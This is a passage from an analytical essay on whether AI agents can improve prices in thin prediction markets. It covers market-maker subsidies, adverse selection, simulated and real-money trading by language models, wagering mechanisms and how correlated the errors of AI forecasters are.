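| 1% | 2% | $0.04 | $2,040 |

The $10 market works reasonably well when nobody has thought about the question yet, but it pays almost nothing for refining a small probability. Murphy's agent cost 63 cents a question, and it would still lose money by correcting a probability from 5% to 2%.

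A sponsor who opens every market at 50% also wastes much of the subsidy. If an event is obviously unlikely, the first agent to move the price from 50% to 5% can expect to make $4.95 without adding any new information. Hanson advises opening at the sponsor's own best estimate, which an agent could supply cheaply. If that estimate is 5% and it is right, the expected cost falls to at most $1.99 a question. But the worst case rises to $29.96, because traders would make much more if the unlikely event happened.

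The savings could pay for a larger *b*. With markets opened at 5%, *b* could be about $35 for the same expected cost of $6.93. Correcting 5% to 2% would then be worth 42 cents, more than before but still less than the cost of Murphy's agent.

Other formulas can help a little. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) combines several of them and changes their weights as trading conditions change, while still limiting the sponsor's loss. But Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, proved that for a given maximum loss, no formula can offer more liquidity than another at every price. A sponsor who wants more liquidity near 1% has to accept less near 50%, which may be worthwhile for a list of unlikely disasters.

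Raising *b* doesn't help with questions that take a long time to resolve, where a trader can earn more from bonds than from correcting the price. A larger *b* would only let her buy more shares at the same poor return. Paying interest on her stake would help. Feil and Nendel (2026) report in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* that Polymarket was paying 3.25% a year in July 2026 on positions in certain long-dated markets, such as the one on the next presidential election. A trader who corrected the price from 5% to 2% on a two-year question would earn about 1.6% a year from the correction. With that interest added, she would earn more than she would from a bond paying 4%.

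In 2025 a Polymarket trader proposed a more expensive way to get better prices on AI questions. He wanted donors to give $55,000 for ten AI markets over six months, or about $30 per market per day. The money would go to people who kept competitive offers to buy and sell on the order book. Polymarket was then paying only $5 a day on a market on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that the most profitable traders ignore thin markets and would come if there was more to win. He acknowledged that he stood to gain from the plan.

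The plan comes to $5,500 a market. An LMSR sponsor willing to lose that much on each of ten questions could set *b* at about $7,900. Correcting a price from 5% to 2% would then be worth $96, enough to pay for some research. With *b* at $10, the same $55,000 would cover about 7,900 questions, but the same correction would be worth only 12 cents. The money would also buy roughly 88,000 of Murphy's forecasts without a market.

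Polymarket pays people who post offers, whether or not the price becomes more accurate. The LMSR sponsor pays only if the final price gives the true outcome a higher probability than the opening price did. I expect the LMSR to be better value on a question that only a few agents will look at. The proposal's advantage is that it might attract skilled people on a platform where they already trade.

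### An agent that quotes its own prices

A quoting agent could do without a sponsor if it made a profit. Suppose an agent gives the court case over a state AI law a 20% chance, and offers to buy at 18 cents and sell at 22. If 20% is right, it makes 2 cents a share on average. But suppose a lawyer who has read the filings knows the chance is really 40%, and buys at 22 cents. The agent loses 18 cents on each of those shares on average, which wipes out the profit on nine shares sold to uninformed buyers. This is adverse selection, and the agent can't avoid it by refusing to trade with the lawyer, because it doesn't know which customer she is.

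*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity began buying "no" contracts. The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos didn't attend. Anyone who had been offering to buy "yes" at the old price lost money to people who knew the answer. An employee who knows what is in a developer's unpublished safety tests would have the same advantage.

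Market makers on Kalshi still make a profit. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades and found that informed trading was heaviest in markets about a particular person or company. Yet market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract there, compared with 0.82 cents in markets on share indices, cryptocurrency prices and economic statistics. They made 16.34 cents on each of the 63.4% of contracts they won and lost 23.13 cents on each of the others. They profited because other traders were too optimistic and overpaid for yes contracts, while the market makers held the other side until the event failed to happen.

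This is a problem for an agent that quotes prices in thinly traded markets. The optimists whose bets cover a market maker's losses to insiders mostly bet on popular subjects like Bezos and the Super Bowl. Few of them will bet on a federal court's ruling on a state law, but an insider would still have good reason to.

Zang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, market makers on an order book stay profitable by setting prices that informed traders won't accept and making their money from everyone else. The informed traders go instead to an LMSR market, where a formula sets the price and every trade is accepted. Their data fit the claim about market makers. In Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets, regular market makers earned 91.4% of their profit when the contracts settled and under 9% by trading before then. However, five-minute bets on Bitcoin are very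 different from a two-year question about AI law, and the sample included no LMSR market, so it couldn't show whether informed traders move to one. If the model is right, a profitable quoting agent would tend to drive away the best-informed traders.

*Calibrated Agents as Market Makers*, a 2026 preprint, asks how accurate an agent must be to make money this way. Its condition is

s > 2φα

where *s* is the spread, α (alpha) is the average distance between the agent's forecasts and the true probabilities, and φ (phi) is the fraction of that error that turns into a loss on an average trade. φ is higher when more of the agent's customers know better than it does. The agent earns half the spread on each trade and loses φ × α to adverse selection, so it makes a profit if s/2 is greater than φα. If its forecasts are off by 6 percentage points on average and φ is 0.5, it loses 3 cents a trade and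 needs a spread of more than 6 cents.

According to the preprint, agents may be most useful in neglected markets with no human market makers, because an agent can tolerate a larger error when the existing spread is wider. A 20-cent contract with a 4-cent spread would leave room for an average error of up to 4 points if φ is 0.5. But a spread can be wide because insiders have already driven market makers away, in which case φ is also high and the room for error is smaller than the spread suggests.

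Profit is also a poor measure of how useful the prices are. If an agent forecasts 1% when the true probability is 2%, its error is one percentage point, and with φ at 0.5 it would make money on any spread above 1 cent. With a spread of 2 cents around its forecast, it would buy at zero and sell at 2 cents. A reader could not tell from those prices whether the risk was 0.5% or 2%.

The preprint simulated 3,000 markets with settings based on Polymarket data. Its agents made money about 68–70% of the time, whether they were well or badly calibrated. Calibration mattered more for the size of the profit, which averaged $5.83 a market for the best-calibrated agents and $1.72 for the worst. The simulations left out competing agents and the risk of holding a large position.

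The preprint also tested five leading language models, but on only 15 real questions. Their forecasts were within 0.029 of the Polymarket price on average, but as far as 0.437 from the truth. A developer who judged an agent by its closeness to market prices would badly underestimate its errors and set the spread far too narrow.

The larger number, 0.437, probably measures distance from the outcome, which is always 0 or 1, because nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event. Even a forecaster who correctly gave each event a 30% chance would be off by 0.42 on average. And if a model was within 0.029 of the price and 0.437 from the outcome, the price was at least 0.408 from the outcome. So the models may have forecast about as well as anyone could, or they may have shared the market's mistakes. Fifteen questions are too few to tell which, but in either case the models' agreement with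 the market was not evidence that they were accurate.

The risk that the simulations ignored could ruin an agent with good forecasts. If it sells 100 yes shares at 22 cents on an event with a 20% chance, it expects to make $2 but has one chance in five of losing $78. Feil and Nendel work out that a market maker holding too many shares should lower its prices, so that it sells more easily and buys less, and that one that has sold too many should raise them. In their simulations, this greatly reduced the risk and gave up little expected profit, compared with always maximizing immediate profit.

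The model assumes that the market price is the correct probability, but nobody knows the correct probability for a neglected question. It also covers only one contract at a time. An agent that quotes prices on 1,000 unrelated events can expect its wins and losses to even out, but one serious AI incident could settle dozens of safety questions the same way on the same day.

### When every trader has read the same news

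Suppose the insiders stay away and all the traders are agents. If the agents use the same model and read the same articles, they will arrive at much the same probability, and none of them will have a reason to trade at that price. This is the no-trade theorem again, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in a general form in 1982.

The result doesn't hold under all conditions. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) finds that trading stops if investors' appetite for risk doesn't depend on their wealth, and continues if it does. But the investors in that model start with different private signals, which the price reveals only in part, and agents that have all read the same articles have no such signals to trade on.

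*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) argues that AI agents might keep trading even with identical beliefs. In its model, agents with exactly equal computing power may never settle on a stable strategy, because each keeps adjusting to the others. Li and Deng treat these adjustments as a form of trade. Such trading would make a market look busy, but agents that are only trying to outguess one another add no information about the question being forecast.

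A subsidy gives well-informed agents a reason to trade. As Chen and Pennock point out, if the market maker expects to lose money, the traders as a group can expect to win it. But if ten agents all believe the probability is 20% and the market opens at 50%, the first to arrive moves the price to 20% and expects to make $1.93 with *b* at $10. The other nine earn nothing because they agree with the new price. The sponsor has paid for one forecast, which it could have got by asking one agent.

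The LMSR handles disagreement between agents badly. An agent maximises its expected profit by moving the price to its own forecast, if it can afford to. If ten agents with forecasts between 10% and 30% each did this in turn, the final price would be the forecast of the last agent to trade. The mean of the ten would usually be more accurate, as Alur and colleagues found with repeated runs of their own system. The market does better than its last trader only if each agent treats the earlier trades as evidence and updates its forecast. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, found that language models can do this in simple cases but not in the hardest one he tried.

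### Asking the agents directly

Agents don't need a prize to do the work, so the obvious alternative to a market is to ask several of them for a probability and average the answers. With only one participant, the two methods are nearly the same. Hanson notes in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that his markets turn into simple scoring rules when trading is thin, which means they pay one forecaster according to her accuracy.

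Averaging is less satisfactory when the agents belong to different companies. One may have a private database on court cases and deserve more weight on legal questions, but every company has an incentive to say that its agent deserves more weight. A wagering mechanism deals with this by having each agent submit a probability and a stake. In the standard version, each participant receives

payout = stake × (own score − average score of all participants, weighted by stake)

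Suppose agent A says 10% and stakes $10, agent B says 30% and stakes $5, and the event doesn't happen. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.91, and the average weighted by stake is 0.963. A wins about 27 cents and B loses the same amount. The group's forecast, also weighted by stake, is 16.7%. Nobody has to quote a price, and neither agent has to wait for someone to trade with.

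Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, identify a weakness in this version. An agent that expects to beat the average should stake as much as the rules allow, and one that doesn't should stake nothing, so the stakes carry little information about how much better one agent is than another. Their solution compares each agent only with the others and adds a charge that grows with the square of the stake:

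payout = stake × (own score − others' score − c × stake)

The best stake is then the agent's expected advantage divided by 2*c*. If *c* is 0.001, an agent that expects to beat the others by 0.02 should stake $10, and one that expects to beat them by 0.01 should stake $5. An agent does best by reporting its honest probability, whatever the others do. The organiser may have to add money but can cap the amount in advance, as with the LMSR.

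Luo and colleagues tested this on four sets of exam-style questions and one forecasting benchmark, using language models that learned from experience how much to stake. The method predicted about as well as methods in which a central program sets the weights with access to each model's internal state or private material. That is a good result for companies that won't share their data. Someone who runs all the agents doesn't need stakes, since she can set the weights from their past scores. The agents also report only once, so the organiser would have to repeat the exercise when news arrives, while a market can stay open.

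This leaves private knowledge as the best argument for a market, and the evidence that prices reflect it is mixed. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's review of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. He also cites a field study by Bossaerts and colleagues of markets that used the LMSR. Informed traders were a small minority, but markets that had them forecast better than those without.

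*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), by contrast, found larger forecasting errors in markets with more signs of adverse selection. Its measure is based on one-sided trading, which can come from a crowd chasing a rumour as well as from insiders, so the result doesn't show that informed traders make prices worse. But it does mean that a burst of confident buying doesn't prove that any of the buyers are informed.

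Traders can't earn much from secrets in small markets. With *b* at $10 and a price of 5%, an employee who is certain that her company will disclose an incident can make at most $29.96. If she is certain that it won't, she can make at most 51 cents. Few people would risk their jobs for either amount. The sponsor would have to raise *b* to about $3,340 to increase the larger prize to $10,000. If the opening price of 5% was right and traders eventually learned every answer, 1,000 such questions would cost the sponsor about $663,000. The prize would also reward employees for breaking confidentiality or causing the event they had bet on. A sponsor who can afford such prizes on a few important questions could instead hire experts who are free to explain what they know.

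## What trading agents do in simulated and live markets

The subsidy calculations assumed that an agent trades whenever it expects to gain. Researchers have now watched language models trade in simulated markets, where the experimenter knows the true probability, and with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. In simulations, the models respond to incentives much as theory predicts, but most of the models that researchers have tracked in real-money trading lost money.

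### A two-year question in the laboratory

When a prediction market's deadline is distant, bonds are more attractive to traders than correcting its price. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated this problem in 400 markets, each with ten copies of GPT-5.2 trading with $10,000 apiece. The event in each market had a true probability of 5% or 95%, which the traders did not know. Each trader saw 200 random draws made at that probability, so one who counted 11 successes could estimate 5.5%. After ten rounds of trading, the traders put their remaining cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a riskier one that resembled a stock fund.

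The event was either four days or two years away, and the market either paid interest on the traders' contracts or did not.

| | Average price error | Wealth held in contracts | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% | 1.3 cents |
| 2 years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% | 2.7 cents |
| 4 days, interest | 2.0 points | 74% | 1.1 cents |
| 2 years, interest | 2.1 points | 62% | 2.3 cents |

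Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that. An earlier economic model predicted a bias of about 6 points, so Maresca suggests the long-horizon problem may be overstated. Paying interest affected participation much more, raising the share of wealth in the two-year market from 17% to 62%.

Real prices look worse than the simulated ones. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices more than a month before closing are too close to 50%. With Le's average correction for Kalshi, a contract priced at 10 cents has about a 5% chance of paying out, and a political contract at that price about 2%. Tied-up money may not be the main cause, since confident partisans betting against each other could also keep prices near 50%. Maresca's design better isolates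 the effect of the wait, because the traders had equally good evidence whether the wait was short or long.

Maresca's simulation cannot show how many real traders would participate. Its agents got their evidence free and had no other contracts to trade, whereas a real agent would have to pay for its research on a court case, and its owner could have it bet on football instead. Maresca also dropped cautious agents after pilot runs because they rarely traded.

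The simulated prices were also less accurate than the traders' information allowed. The best of the four markets was off by 2.0 points. A trader who reported the share of successes in her own 200 draws would be off by about 1.2 points on average, and someone who pooled all ten traders' draws would be off by about 0.4. Some of the market error comes from using the last trade as the price, since that price jumps between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, but the average price over all ten rounds was still off by at least 1.7 points. This is another reason for a sponsor who runs all the agents to ask them for their estimates directly.

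### When agents forecast one another

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models into a laboratory market that economists had used to study bubbles among people. Six traders forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays a dividend of 3 a period when the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. The price in each period is

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

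The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 117 if everyone forecasts 120, so an excited group pushes the price close to its own forecast.

Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods. In markets with six copies of one model, five of the 15 models formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Five of six groups of people also formed bubbles. Prices stayed at or very near 60 in the markets of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the most capable models tested. A market with one copy each of six different models was far less predictable. It formed a bubble in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves.

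The capable models joined in the bubbles because doing so was profitable. When Saxena and colleagues placed one copy of Gemini 3 Flash among five bubble-prone agents, it first forecast 60, then switched to predicting the other agents' forecasts. It earned more than they did and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously, which dampened the swings.

The price of a prediction-market contract is harder to inflate because the contract pays at most $1 and eventually settles. An agent that holds its contracts until they settle doesn't need to guess what other agents think. But on a two-year question, an agent may plan to sell after a month, and its profit then depends on next month's price. The price of an AI-incident contract might therefore rise only because several agents expect it to keep rising.

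### Accurate forecasts, losing trades

Replaying recorded markets is a cheap way to test a trading agent. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026, covering the price of Bitcoin, the temperature in New York and two football games. The simulator charged fees. A trader who accepts an existing offer pays 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract.

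| Trader | Return after fees | Contracts traded |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (GPT-4.1 nano) | −2.77% | 2,077 |
| Random trader | −0.13% | 83 |
| Rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average | +1.67% | 714 |

The model did worse than the random trader mainly because it traded 25 times as much. It lost 5.3 cents per contract, while the random trader lost 6.2. The rule's profit isn't reliable either, because nearly all of it came from the Bitcoin event. We can't learn much about today's agents from four events and a very small model, but the results show how costly it is to trade often without knowing more than the market.

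*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the rule for betting on them. The forecasts came from Raven-Agent, the team's own trading agent on Polymarket, and had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

| Betting rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that disagrees with the price | 58 | −10.7% |
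| Same trades, with larger stakes on larger disagreements | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on the trades that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Same checks, with Raven-Agent's own stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The second row is the most relevant to whether agents will correct neglected prices. Where this agent disagreed most with the market, the market was usually right. In a market without other traders, the agent's mistakes would have set the price.

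The profit in the last row is weak evidence, because the same 42 trades lost money at equal stakes and a few large winning bets could explain the difference. Raven-Agent gained $53.92 in live trading, but it made only 20 predictions, which are too few to support a conclusion.

Raven-Agent's rules would also keep it away from most safety questions. It drops markets with little liquidity, then ranks the others by expected return per month:

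score = (forecast / price − 1) × 30 / days until resolution

Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance to an event two years away that the market prices at 5 cents. Its score, the expected return per 30 days, is 1 × 30/730 = 0.04. A 50-cent contract that closes in a week, to which the agent gives 55%, scores 0.1 × 30/7 = 0.43. The agent would choose the second contract, even though it thinks the first is worth twice its market price. This is sensible for someone investing her own money, and the same preference for quick results keeps people out of the long tail.

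*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest real-money trial, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and place orders every 15 to 45 minutes without human help. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Their combined $60,000 fell to about $45,600.

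Frequent trading probably contributed to the poor results, since Zhang and colleagues note that the spread is often 2 to 5 cents. But it can't be the only cause, because Grok 4.1 Fast made only 129 trades, the fewest of the six models, and still did worst. More research didn't improve results, though models whose first bet on a market tended to be right did better.

The same six models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks, and there they could search the whole exchange for markets. They lost 1.1% on average there and 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. They may have picked better markets when they had the choice, or risked less; one of them made no trades. Four newer models seemed to do better, but they traded for only three days with pretend money, and the simulation filled every order, while live agents often found nobody willing to trade at their price.

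These results come from early 2026, before the FutureEval seasons in which bots matched professionals, and the models had only basic tools. A better agent would probably lose less, but matching the market's accuracy would not be enough to profit, because the agent would have no advantage and would still pay the spread on every trade. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which leading models matched the market's accuracy but failed to break even. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which tested models on American shares and Polymarket, found that high scores in a popular chatbot ranking did not imply better trading, and that some models adapted well to live news.

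*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that some agents made money in live trading of shares and cryptocurrencies, often beating a buy-and-hold strategy. But one agent design trading Tesla shares lost 39% with one underlying model and gained 22% with another. When researchers try many combinations of agent design and model over a short period, a few are likely to finish ahead by luck.

### Who wins on the live platforms

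The reports of the most spectacular profits come from founders. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that one founder told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes it, and it may be true. But it would be weak evidence about trading agents in general, because people whose bots lost their money are less likely to talk about them at conferences.

If 57,000 people each start with $35 and make fair bets until they reach $2 million or lose everything, on average one of them will reach $2 million by luck alone. Luck would be a much less plausible explanation if a bot got there through thousands of small bets, so the full trading record would be better evidence of skill than the final balance. The founder also told Alexander that he could not repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar bots were competing for what was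 left. Neglected markets have little easy money even without that competition.

Data on whole platforms avoid this bias because they include the losers. A study by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, described in the Jerusalem Post, covered 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that traded about $13.76 billion from 2023 to 2025. Roughly 3% of traders did most of the work of moving prices towards the right answer. LeCompte (2026) adds in *Wisdom of a Few?* that these skilled traders and the market makers, who are only 0.1% of accounts, took more than 30% of the profits.

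Profit alone was a poor guide to skill. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts qualified as skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, so someone who copied the most profitable bots would mostly be copying lucky ones. LeCompte reports that only 44% of the traders classed as skilled still qualified when the researchers tested them on other data.

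If 3.14% of traders are skilled and they choose markets at random, a market with 20 traders has a 53% chance (0.9686²⁰) of having no skilled trader. The real chance is probably higher in neglected markets, because skilled traders go where they can earn more. A good agent could supply the missing skill. The study doesn't show whether agents already do, because Polymarket accounts are pseudonymous and a skilled trader could be a person, a simple program or a language model.

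Other records suggest that heavy traders usually lose money. A second study of Polymarket found that 70.8% of users had lost money and that the top 1% took 84% of the gains (reported in Edelstein 2026, *Study*). According to Zang and colleagues, that study covers 588 million trades and describes insider trading as an unlikely explanation for the biggest winners' returns. Pew Research Center looked at the 11% of Polymarket users who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, or about 24 a day, some of whom must use software. The typical user in this group lost about $140.

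### Who quotes prices in thin markets

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined market makers, the accounts that post offers, in 600 Polymarket markets. The median market had the equivalent of about 32 market makers of equal size, but one to three accounts dominated in thin or niche markets. If one of those accounts switches off its program, many of the market's offers may disappear. The 600 markets were mostly about cryptocurrency and sport, so even the niche ones may not resemble a market on AI law.

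Markets on unlikely events show a similar divide. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (2026) recorded the offers on September 24, 2026 in 673 Polymarket markets where the less likely outcome cost between half a cent and 5 cents. In the 159 markets with at least $100,000 on offer, a buyer of 10,000 shares (about $200 at 2 cents a share) would typically have paid 12% more than the midpoint. Many of the other markets could not fill larger orders.

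The paper proposes an automated market maker that would cover many unlikely events from one portfolio. By the paper's calculations, the market maker would have been cheaper than the existing offers or the only way to trade in 64% of the less liquid markets for an order of 10,000 shares, and in all of them for an order of 100,000. Nobody has yet run it with real money, and the calculations do not test whether the events tend to happen together.

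The same paper checked 907 unlikely outcomes on Polymarket that had resolved. Prices a month before resolution implied that 20.9 of them would happen, and 14 did. If the prices were right and the events independent, a shortfall this large would occur about 8% of the time, so it could be luck. The shortfall also fits Le's finding that prices long before resolution are too close to 50%. The paper found no sign that traders had underestimated unlikely events in markets that met its minimum trading volume.

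### Whether more quoting improves the price

A narrow bid-ask spread lowers trading costs but doesn't guarantee an accurate price. Chakraborty, Das and Peabody (2015), in *Price Evolution in a Continuous Double Auction Prediction Market*, simulated markets in which traders with imperfect information placed orders partly at random. Adding an LMSR market maker generally narrowed the spread and gave traders better deals, but did not necessarily bring the price closer to the truth. This problem was greater when traders' beliefs varied more. It may arise because the market maker's formula includes no forecast and dampens every price move, including moves toward the truth.

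Narrow spreads may also vanish when they would be most useful. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, gives the example of a contract on an inflation figure. Professional market makers keep the spread small before the announcement. Once the figure is out, the fastest traders react almost at once, and slower traders may find the good offers gone. Dalen argues that a market could therefore become more liquid on average yet harsher for slow traders. The work is so far only a research plan, demonstrated on 320 invented markets whose patterns Dalen describes as "designed rather than discovered".

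The best evidence that extra liquidity can improve accuracy comes from an experiment with people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary order book with an LMSR market, using data from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The randomized experiment included more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The LMSR prices were more accurate, and their advantage seemed largest soon after a question opened and on questions with few traders, which are the conditions found in the long tail.

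The same researchers found that choosing better forecasters mattered more than choosing between a market and a poll. Markets and polls were about equally accurate, but small groups of people with excellent records were much more accurate than larger groups.

Two studies of betting suggest that the effect of extra trading depends on who does it. Brown and Yang, in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, found that betting prices for a London tennis tournament were less informative in years when a major football tournament clashed with it and drew bettors away. But *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) found that new opinion polls brought a rush of inexperienced traders to Intrade, an early prediction market, and made its election prices worse until experienced traders arrived some hours later. An agent that quotes prices all day from a poor forecast could do similar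 harm, and on a neglected question, experienced traders may never come to correct it.

### The markets that researchers study

Very little of this evidence is about neglected markets. Zhang and colleagues gave their models Polymarket search tools that screened out markets with little liquidity or volume. Le excluded contracts with fewer than ten trades and all trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, where many forecasts of serious dangers would fall. The main exceptions are the low-activity questions in Atanasov and colleagues' experiment and the thinner markets in the two studies of Polymarket's offers. However, the traders in the experiment were human, and the two Polymarket studies measured the cost of trading, not whether agents made prices more accurate.

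Questions about AI safety are rarer still. The Kalshi contracts in Prediction Arena included an AI category, but it covered subjects such as which company's model ranks highest. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, 3,969 of roughly a million markets (0.4%) were about science and technology, and only some of those could concern AI. None of the trading studies reports separate results for safety questions.

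A sponsor could run a direct test by opening LMSR markets on 400 neglected questions, letting agents trade in a random half, and comparing the prices in each half with the outcomes. With *b* at $10, the sponsor would lose at most $2,772 across all 400 markets, plus the cost of running the agents.

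## How far AI forecasters make the same mistakes

Averaging several agents' forecasts works because their mistakes partly cancel out, and a market among agents relies on the same effect. If one agent overrates a rumour and another misses a court filing, the average will often be closer to the truth than either forecast. But if both miss the filing, averaging won't correct the error.

Agents could easily miss the same things, because many of them run on the same models. Metaculus surveyed bot developers after the spring 2026 FutureEval season. The ten highest-placed developers who replied all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version of GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

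### What ten forecasters are worth

On a single question, the gain from averaging follows from a standard identity, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to language models:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between each forecast and the mean of all of them. Averaging forecasts lowers their average squared error by this amount, so averaging identical forecasts gains nothing. Suppose two agents give an event 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The mean forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of 0.01 equals the diversity, since each forecast is 10 percentage points from the mean and 0.1² = 0.01.

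Over many questions, the gain depends on the error correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if two forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, with an error variance of σ² each, and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For *n* independent forecasters it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

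effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

However large the group, this can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.7, increasing the group from ten forecasters to 100 adds the equivalent of about a twentieth of a forecaster.

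Long before language models, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For example, according to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining the COVID-19 case forecasts that research teams sent to an American forecasting hub would have brought a 97% improvement if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, but the actual improvement was 34%. Most of the models belonged to a few families, and correlations within a family were often above 0.95.

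The correlation doesn't capture every shared mistake. If ten agents put every probability 5 points too low, their average will also be 5 points too low. This shared error doesn't affect the correlation, which is calculated after subtracting each forecaster's average error.

### Three models and 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlate. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. But the formula for the effective number of independent forecasters gives 1.2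 for three models, and 1.3 is the ceiling for any number of models with that mean correlation.

These older models were not forecasting agents. They were given only the question and its background, could not search for news, and had to answer with a number and no reasoning. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.084. Their training data may also have included some of the answers. But when Spiro dropped 154 questions on which all three models had given extremely confident, correct forecasts, the mean correlation barely changed, at 0.78.

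A more serious problem is that this measure counts luck as a shared mistake. Suppose two forecasters both know that an event has a 30% chance of happening, and say so. If it happens, each has an error of −0.7, and if it doesn't, +0.3. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake.

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their mistakes are completely independent. Suppose every event on a list has a 30% chance, and each forecaster flips her own coin on every question to decide whether to say 10% or 50%. The randomness of the outcome contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the variance of her error, and her own mistake contributes 0.2² = 0.04. Two such forecasters share only the first part, so the correlation between their errors is 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84, which is higher than Spiro found for the three models.

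The formula counts ten of these coin-flippers as only 1.2 forecasters. Yet averaging them lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.214, and the best possible score is 0.21, so averaging removes nine tenths of the avoidable error. The formula is right about the Brier score, but it doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from shared bad luck.

Spiro also writes that the models fail in the same direction. That is true of any forecasters on a yes-or-no question, because if the event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% was too low.

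The crowd's score allows a rough estimate of how much of the models' shared error was avoidable. From Spiro's figures, two models share a squared error of about 0.125 on average, and each has about 0.04 of its own. If the crowd's whole score of 0.084 was luck, about 0.04 of the shared error was avoidable. Roughly half of each model's avoidable error was then common to both, a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation would be higher if the crowd made avoidable mistakes too. Even at 0.5, averaging any number of such models would reduce avoidable error no more than averaging two independent ones. However, some of the shared error may come from lacking news that the crowd could read.

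For comparison, Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. That range comes from earlier research, not these 568 questions, so it doesn't show that the models are more alike than people are. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions, made on the same dates with the same information, so that luck would raise both correlations. The people would also have to be about as accurate as the models, because forecasters with less individual error have more highly correlated errors. If the coin-flippers were off by 10 points instead of 20, their correlation would rise to 0.95.

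Metaculus already has much of the necessary data, since ten Pros and more than a hundred bots forecast the same 99 questions in the spring. But the Pros could read one another's forecasts, which probably made their errors more alike than if they had worked alone.

### Whether people pick up the models' errors

If human forecasters absorb the models' biases, comparing agents with a crowd will reveal less of those biases. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after February 1, 2023.

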